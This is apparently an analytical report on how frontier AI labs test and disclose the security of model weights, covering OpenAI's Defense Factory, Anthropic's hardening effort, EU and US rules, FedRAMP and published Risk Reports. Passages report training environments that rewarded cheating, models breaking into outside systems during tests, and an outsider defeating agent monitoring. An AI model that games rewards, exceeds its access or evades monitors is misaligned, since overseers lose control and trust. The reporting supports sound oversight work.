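A company that takes 43 days to patch a flaw will be too late if attackers need only four days to exploit it. But attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026 by late September, so the 141 exploited flaws in Google's count are roughly one in 500. A lab that can guess which flaws attackers will use needs to hurry only with those. Some companies try to patch likely targets before CISA lists them. Abbasi found that these early patches rose by 30% in 2025, but their share of all cases fell from 16.6% to 12.1% because the total grew faster.

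These figures are weak evidence about flaws that exist only at one lab. There is no public notice or patch to study for a carelessly granted permission, so an attacker usually has to get inside to find it. Spies have time to look, since the median intruder in the espionage cases that Google's incident responders investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 122 days, according to Kutscher. A permission error that takes eight months to fix would be open for about twice that long.

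According to Otto, Google's researchers also found that the automated attack tools traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces. A lab that can't patch in time may therefore still catch the intruder if its alerts work and someone reads them.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

The best-documented attempt by an AI lab to speed up repair is OpenAI's Defense Factory. It grew out of an internal "code red", in which OpenAI put more than 250 people to work across over 100 service areas. The work took priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI is now building a permanent loop with five stages:

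1. Inventory: agents combine cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data into a list of what the company runs, and link exposed systems to their code and owners.
2. Discovery: agents scan the code and explore attack paths, then add their findings to reports from other sources.
3. Validation: agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, which the system discards after each run.
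4. Ownership: agents identify the team responsible and give it the evidence.
5. Verified repair: agents write and test a patch, people review it, and after deployment somebody or something checks that the flaw has gone.

Each stage adds what it learns to a shared record, so later rounds can concentrate on changes and unresolved risks. OpenAI published several figures from the work:

| Figure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
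|---|---|---|
| 53 urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | Repairs can be fast when people drop other work | How many issues remained, and how long these 53 had waited |
| 37% of findings were duplicates | Raw counts exaggerate the work | How many separate flaws there were |
| 90.6% of ownership assignments accepted | Most findings reached the right team | Whether the team then acted |
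| 19.5% of findings reproduced at runtime | Agents could demonstrate about a fifth of the flaws | Whether the others were harmless |
| 0.81% false positives after validation | Very few findings that passed this stage were wrong | How many real flaws failed to pass |
| 0.53% of fixes rolled back | Fixes rarely caused enough trouble to be undone | Whether they closed the flaw |

The staff and service figures measure effort. OpenAI doesn't say how many service areas it has, so 100 could be nearly all of them or only half.

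The 53 quick closures are weaker evidence for continuous discovery than they appear. OpenAI began by gathering existing findings into one list, so many of the 53 had probably been reported already. If so, they had stayed open because the company lacked people with the time or authority to fix them, as critics of continuous testing would predict.

Removing duplicates and validating findings can shorten an engineer's list considerably. Of 1,000 raw findings, 370 would be duplicates. Agents would reproduce about 195 if the 19.5% applies to all 1,000, or about 123 if it applies only to the 630 distinct ones. OpenAI doesn't specify which. The lab in the table above would need 50 weeks to work through the raw findings and six to ten weeks to work through the reproduced ones.

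But some of the discarded findings are real. Agents sometimes failed to reproduce a flaw because the test copy lacked a component or had different settings. OpenAI worked on distinguishing these cases from findings that truly didn't reproduce, and it keeps inconclusive results on file. If 5% of 500 unreproduced findings were real, a lab that ignored them would leave 25 flaws unfixed.

The rollback rate is the easiest figure to misread. Engineers undo a patch when it breaks something, so a patch that has no effect gives them no reason to undo it. OpenAI does test whether its patches work, but the 0.53% rollback rate doesn't measure that.

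OpenAI's most useful discovery was a gap between merging patches and deploying them. Merging a patch changes the source code, but the flaw remains on every machine that still runs the old version. Some machines may not restart for weeks, particularly during a long job. A lab that closes the ticket when the patch is merged will therefore understate how long it was exposed. OpenAI expanded its checks and began posting a comment when it confirmed a fix, but left automatic reopening of tickets switched off while it worked out how to allow for deployment delays. OpenAI still describes the retest of deployed fixes as "proposed", so this stage of the workflow seems to be the least finished.

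OpenAI's playbook for other companies recommends measuring whether deployed fixes "close exposures faster, without breaking services". OpenAI's own account doesn't include that measurement, the total number of findings, or the number still open. The account is good evidence that agents can sort findings and write usable patches at scale, but it can't show that OpenAI's backlog of open findings shrank.

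OpenAI also sells the tools it describes. Its coding product, Codex, produced all the patches, and the account ends by inviting readers to apply for its cyber models or talk to their account team. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced an earlier version of these products, argued that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities". It also describes a five-day sprint on open-source software that raised hundreds of issues for review and merged dozens of patches, with more to follow. Some of those issues were surely duplicates or mistakes, but even a well-funded project with AI-written patches found problems faster than it could finish fixing them.

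People still review the important changes, so review could become the next bottleneck. The playbook cites the finance-software company Ramp, where agents fixed about 100 issues in six days and people reviewed every patch. That is about 17 patches a day, which a few engineers could manage. Reviewing ten times as many would require a much larger team or mean reading each patch less carefully.

### Anthropic's hardening effort

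Anthropic took a different approach in April 2026. It had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses" because its model Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls weren't built for, and it was adding new infrastructure very quickly.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date because a team can't meet them just by waiting. But Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

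Most of the changes Anthropic lists are structural. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations and shared services. In the laptop example, reducing standing access might have removed the automated account's access, and blocking outgoing traffic might have stopped the theft even if nobody had noticed the account. Structural changes like these also close similar paths that no tester has found.

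That same month, Anthropic used a different method to control a queue of another kind of flaw. It was creating training environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them, and environments that rewarded cheating had begun to appear faster than it could fix them. It froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. The freeze worked because it prevented new problems while people fixed the old ones. But Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, a mistake that a security team trying to shorten its queue could easily make too.

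Anthropic says the hardening effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place. Exit criteria can ensure that teams finish the listed work, but they don't ensure that the list includes everything that needs hardening.

### What a yearly deadline can achieve

Supporters of periodic assessment think the stream of tickets from continuous testing leads engineers to make small repairs. Suppose that over a year a lab's tests find 60 automated accounts with access to weights they don't need. Each time, an engineer removes the permission in an hour and closes the ticket. Replacing permanent access with short-lived permissions would prevent the problem, but might take 1,000 hours. One ticket doesn't justify that much work, and the engineer who handles it doesn't have the authority to order it.

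A yearly report can present the 60 accounts as one failure with one cause. If the report goes to the board with a named executive and a deadline, as remediation plans in European bank tests go to a regulator, somebody has to pay for the larger repair or explain why not. ISACA, a professional body for auditors, similarly urges security leaders to move from piecemeal patching to "systemic remediation" in *AI Has Squeezed the Vulnerability Exploitation Clock* (2026).

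Fixing a shared cause can clear a backlog as quickly as doubling repair capacity. A lab that receives 30 findings a week, fixes 20 and has 520 open could clear the list in a year by doubling its capacity to 40 a week. If half of all its findings have one cause, a structural repair would remove 260 from the list at once and cut new findings to 15 a week. The existing engineers could then clear the other 260, also in a year.

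The evidence that yearly reports lead to such repairs is weaker. The Bank of England's tests keep finding the same basic weaknesses, even though each test ends with a remediation plan. Both labs also began their largest efforts for reasons other than a yearly report. Anthropic's security team acted on its own view of where AI agents were heading, and OpenAI responded to what its new models could find.

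Both efforts did depend on senior managers who were willing to stop other work. OpenAI's playbook argues for continuous defence, but it still tells companies to begin with an executive sponsor, a pause in lower-priority projects and a six-week plan. Structural repairs do seem to need authority and a deadline, as the periodic view holds, but a lab can get both without waiting for an annual test. It could group its tickets by cause every month and send the largest group to an executive who can fund a permanent repair. Continuous tests would then help check the repair. For example, if the lab has abolished permanent access to the weights, a nightly search should find no accounts that still have it.

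## Whether outsiders can rely on the results

A lab that attacks its own systems every night may know its defences well, but nobody outside sees the results. A customer or minister sees a certificate, which is usually narrow in scope and may describe last year's systems. Supporters of periodic assessment argue that even recent evidence gives the public no assurance if nobody outside the lab can check it. Supporters of continuous testing reply that an independent report is of little use once the lab has replaced the systems it describes.

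To rely on a test, an outsider needs an independent tester, a known scope and disclosure of the results. Suppose a lab announces that a renowned firm attacked its systems for 12 weeks. If the scope left out weight storage, the test provides no evidence about how secure the weights are. If the lab keeps the report to itself, outsiders can't rule out that the firm reached the weights in the first week.

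| Evidence | Independent tester? | Do outsiders know the scope? | Do outsiders see the results? | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own continuous testing | No | Rarely | Rarely | Days |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | An auditor, who need not attack anything | Yes, if they read the scope statement | An opinion or certificate, not attack results | Months, or over a year |
| A red-team exercise the lab orders | Mostly | If the lab tells them | If the lab tells them | Months |
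| A threat-led test of a bank | Usually | The regulator does | The regulator does | Up to three years |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is one of three chapters in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and xAI has signed only this chapter.

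Each signatory must name the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups about as strong as the criminal syndicates in RAND's SL3. To get assurance that its defences meet this goal, the company must use:

- regular security reviews by independent outsiders
- frequent red-teaming of network and physical access
- bug bounties for systems that face the public
- periodic integrity tests of staff.

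None of these has a fixed interval, and the first three apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", so an outsider can't tell from a lab's signature whether it tests its defenses weekly or every two years. The drafters did set intervals elsewhere, such as requiring companies to check at least every six months which people and software may access unreleased weights. The stated purpose of the outside reviews is to validate security "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a lab that trusts its own experts could argue that it doesn't need the reviews.

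Signatories must send an unredacted report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. For tests of the model's behaviour, the report must include all relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation. The security requirements are much weaker. The company must describe its defences, explain how they meet its security goal, and attach any available reports from outside reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The chapter doesn't expressly require the results of the lab's own red-team exercises, and a confidentiality clause in a tester's contract might keep an outside report from the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary without the sensitive parts.

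### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *California SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording but requires the description to be "in detail". The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require companies to review the framework every year, but neither requires a penetration test or sets an interval for one.

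Companies must follow the framework they publish, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A lab that promised to have outsiders attack its weight storage every six months would therefore be legally required to arrange those attacks. But the risk of penalties also gives a cautious lawyer a good reason to remove the promise.

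Outsiders also can't assume that a lab would have to report a theft. Under both laws, a theft of model weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or another listed harm. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a model might cause no such harm for years. The EU chapter is stricter and requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of them.

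From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's new AI safety law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. But a compliance audit doesn't test a lab's defenses by attacking them, and a lab that has made only vague promises about security may pass easily.

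### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government, is trying to keep security evidence current. Providers under its older Rev5 rules tended to rush to finish paperwork just before an audit. The newer 20x route has them repeatedly check their services against "Key Security Indicators", which describe what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP calls this persistent validation.

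FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which sets the rules for the route's second pilot, requires providers to check machines and software at least every seven days, or every three days under a stricter version of the rule. They must check everything else at least every three months. They must treat a failed check, or a breakdown in the checking process itself, as a vulnerability.

An independent assessor, or in some cases FedRAMP itself, must then determine whether the checks work and cover the whole service. The assessor generally can't accept screenshots as evidence, and the provider must include the assessment in its application unchanged. This division of work is sensible because the outsider verifies the measuring process, which then supplies fresh results all year.

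The pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and attracted 14 qualifying applications. FedRAMP (2026) found that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and that showing results over time increased users' confidence. But assessors faced "a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". One assessor might read the code behind every check while another sampled a few, and a customer who saw only that FedRAMP had approved both services wouldn't know that one had been examined less thoroughly. FedRAMP concluded that assessors need more guidance.

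FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was open to cloud providers generally, under a single set of rules for 2026. Those rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027 for everyone in the scheme, including providers with Rev5 certificates. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

Continuously checking controls can miss weaknesses that attacking them might reveal. In the laptop example, software could confirm every three days that all staff log in with hardware keys and that all storage is encrypted. Both checks would pass while the attacker used the engineer's open session to reach the automated account and read the weights. A check for automated accounts with unnecessary access would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to include it, and attackers are good at finding weaknesses that nobody thought to check for.

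The pilot's validation rules don't require anyone to attack the service, while Rev5 requires a yearly penetration test. If providers drop that test when they move to 20x, customers will get much more recent evidence that the controls are switched on but less evidence that they stop an attacker.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes more about its weight security than most companies do, but it mainly lists controls. An appendix to its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes ten, including the limit on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, a list of permitted software, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. The appendix explains what each control should achieve but gives no results from attacks on any of them. Anthropic redacted part of the entry on second-person approval and the entire preceding appendix for public safety reasons.

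The same document shows what a published result could look like. Anthropic uses an AI model to watch its coding agents for harmful actions, and reports that the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and 98% of 46 attacks that outside researchers supplied. Readers can discount these figures because they can see that the samples are small and partly artificial. A comparable result for the limit on outgoing data would include how many times testers tried to exceed it and how many times they succeeded.

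ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next, 186-page report, describes the same ten controls and mentions no attack results for them. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Those caveats may well matter more than the controls, since an attacker would look for the exceptions first. The protections still exclude sophisticated insiders and capable states, and Anthropic openly says that no leading developer can yet stop them.

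The August report does include one result from an outsider's attack on Anthropic's internal systems. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test covered monitoring and not the model weights, and "several" and "some" are imprecise, but the report shows that a lab can publish a test result without explaining how to repeat the attack.

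### How Anthropic's policy changed outside review

Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy included plans for periodic, broad testing by independent red-teamers. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, doesn't include them. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which have included outside penetration tests, so the testing may well continue. But most of the outside scrutiny that the policy now describes concerns the Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months.

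In a full review, outsiders receive almost the whole report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can disagree with its conclusions and say whether its redactions are reasonable. The review is required only if a report both covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that would prevent a reader from judging the overall risk.

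Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company briefs regularly, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. It didn't request one for the August report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the Trust should request one next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* lists outside review first among the things that would settle doubts about the report.

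The rules on independence are fairly strong. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on work for AI companies. But the policy calls for experts in evaluating dangerous model capabilities, not in breaking into networks, and their task is to review a document. They could find its reasoning about security convincing even if nobody had attacked the controls it describes. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

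An outside security reviewer could read a lab's raw red-team reports and publish an opinion on whether they support the lab's claims. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments in a similar way. For Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence.

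### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI has published more about repairs than about attacks. Its Defense Factory figures don't show whether anyone reached the model weights, and its statements about SpecterOps and its internal red team give no results. The most specific public evidence about an attack inside the company comes from the July 2026 incident, which was an accident rather than a planned test.

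Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has described its red teams' methods and limits, but not how often they have tried to steal Gemini's weights or how far they got.

Labs don't always answer outsiders' questions fully. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, US Representative Greg Casar asked the company for details. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar also asked in the letter whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones, and Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth.

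### Why labs keep results secret

Labs have a good reason to keep their results secret, because a published attack path helps attackers until the lab closes it, which may take months. Even a summary can help them. If a lab revealed that every successful exercise had started from a supplier's account, spies would know to try those accounts first.

AI labs have another reason to withhold findings, which banks don't share. A future model trained on a description of weaknesses in a lab's monitoring might learn how to avoid the monitoring. Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to ai.rud.is.

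California and New York let companies redact their published documents to protect their cybersecurity. Companies must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and must keep the full text for five years.

The argument for secrecy is strong for the details of an attack path that is still open. It is much weaker for the date of an exercise, the name of the testing firm, the testers' starting point and whether they reached the model weights, especially after the lab has confirmed the repair. CISA and the Bank of England publish findings without naming the organisations involved. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because with only three or four leading labs in a report, readers could probably guess which was which. Delaying publication until after the repair seems a better solution.

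### Outside testers with standing access

A lab could give an outside firm an ordinary engineer's account all year and let it attack whenever it chose. The results would be nearly as current as an internal team's, and the lab couldn't prepare for a known date. The firm would also need the right to publish its findings.

The EU chapter already has similar terms for outsiders who evaluate models after release. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Security testers would often have to wait longer to publish, since repairs can take more time than that.

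A lab could still weaken the arrangement without violating its terms. It could let the testers' account reach the office network but not the new research cluster, or watch that account more closely than others so that the lab's defenders seem more alert than they normally are. It could also renew the firm's contract only if the reports were favorable. To prevent these problems, the testers could use the accounts of randomly chosen staff who have agreed to take part, and the lab could publish a list of the systems it excludes. A body other than the lab could choose the firm and pay it from a common fund.

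Standing access also creates a new attack path, because a spy who broke into the testing firm could use the firm's account. A firm that tested several labs would be an especially attractive target, and its mistakes could affect all of them, as with the supplier whose test environments several labs shared.

### Unannounced tests that a regulator watches

A regulator could instead choose the date and target and have its own staff watch the attack. The public might learn only that the test took place and whether the lab passed, but someone outside the company would have seen the evidence.

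The results depend heavily on who chooses the systems to test. Suppose 20 systems at a lab hold weights, and the lab knows that three of them are weak. If the lab chooses four systems to test, it can avoid all three. If the regulator chooses four at random, there is a 51% chance that at least one is weak, and with two such tests a year the chance rises to 76%.

A lab that knew the test date in advance could tighten its security in the preceding weeks and look much safer than it usually is. An unannounced test is more likely to show the lab's normal level of security.

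The lab can still cheat if somebody warns it of a test, or if it leaves a weak system off the list it gives the regulator. The regulator could limit the first risk by telling very few people about tests in advance, and the second by searching the lab's storage for very large files itself. It would need staff who could tell a serious attack from a gentle one. It would also have to protect its own records, since a file describing how to break into several AI labs would be a prime target for spies.

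### Publishing the share of exercises that reach the weights

Labs could also publish a few numbers every quarter, such as the share of red-team exercises in which the testers reached the model weights. This would reveal little about how the attacks worked, and customers could follow the trend.

But a lab can easily manipulate the share of exercises in which testers reach the model weights. If they succeed in four of ten demanding exercises, the share is 40%. If the lab adds 90 short scripted attacks from its guest wireless network, and all of them fail, the share falls to 4% even though the lab is no safer.

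Even honestly reported figures can also mislead, because there will be so few exercises. If attackers had a 26% chance of reaching the weights in each exercise, they would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten exercises without a loss are therefore compatible with a fairly high risk, even without considering how skilled the attackers were.

Each number needs other facts beside it:

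| Published measure | How a lab could improve it without improving security | What it should publish as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exercises that reached the weights | Add easy exercises | The starting point, length and type of attacker for each |
| Time until the defenders noticed | Use noisy attacks | How many exercises nobody noticed |
| Time to repair | Close tickets before the fix reaches every machine | Retest results, and how many findings remain open |
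| Share of weight-holding systems attacked in the past year | Leave systems off the inventory, or attack them briefly | An outside check of the inventory, and the hours spent on each system |

An outsider would also have to check the numbers against the lab's records. California already forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This law might deter a lab from inventing a result, but it would be much harder to prove that a lab had deliberately made its exercises too easy.
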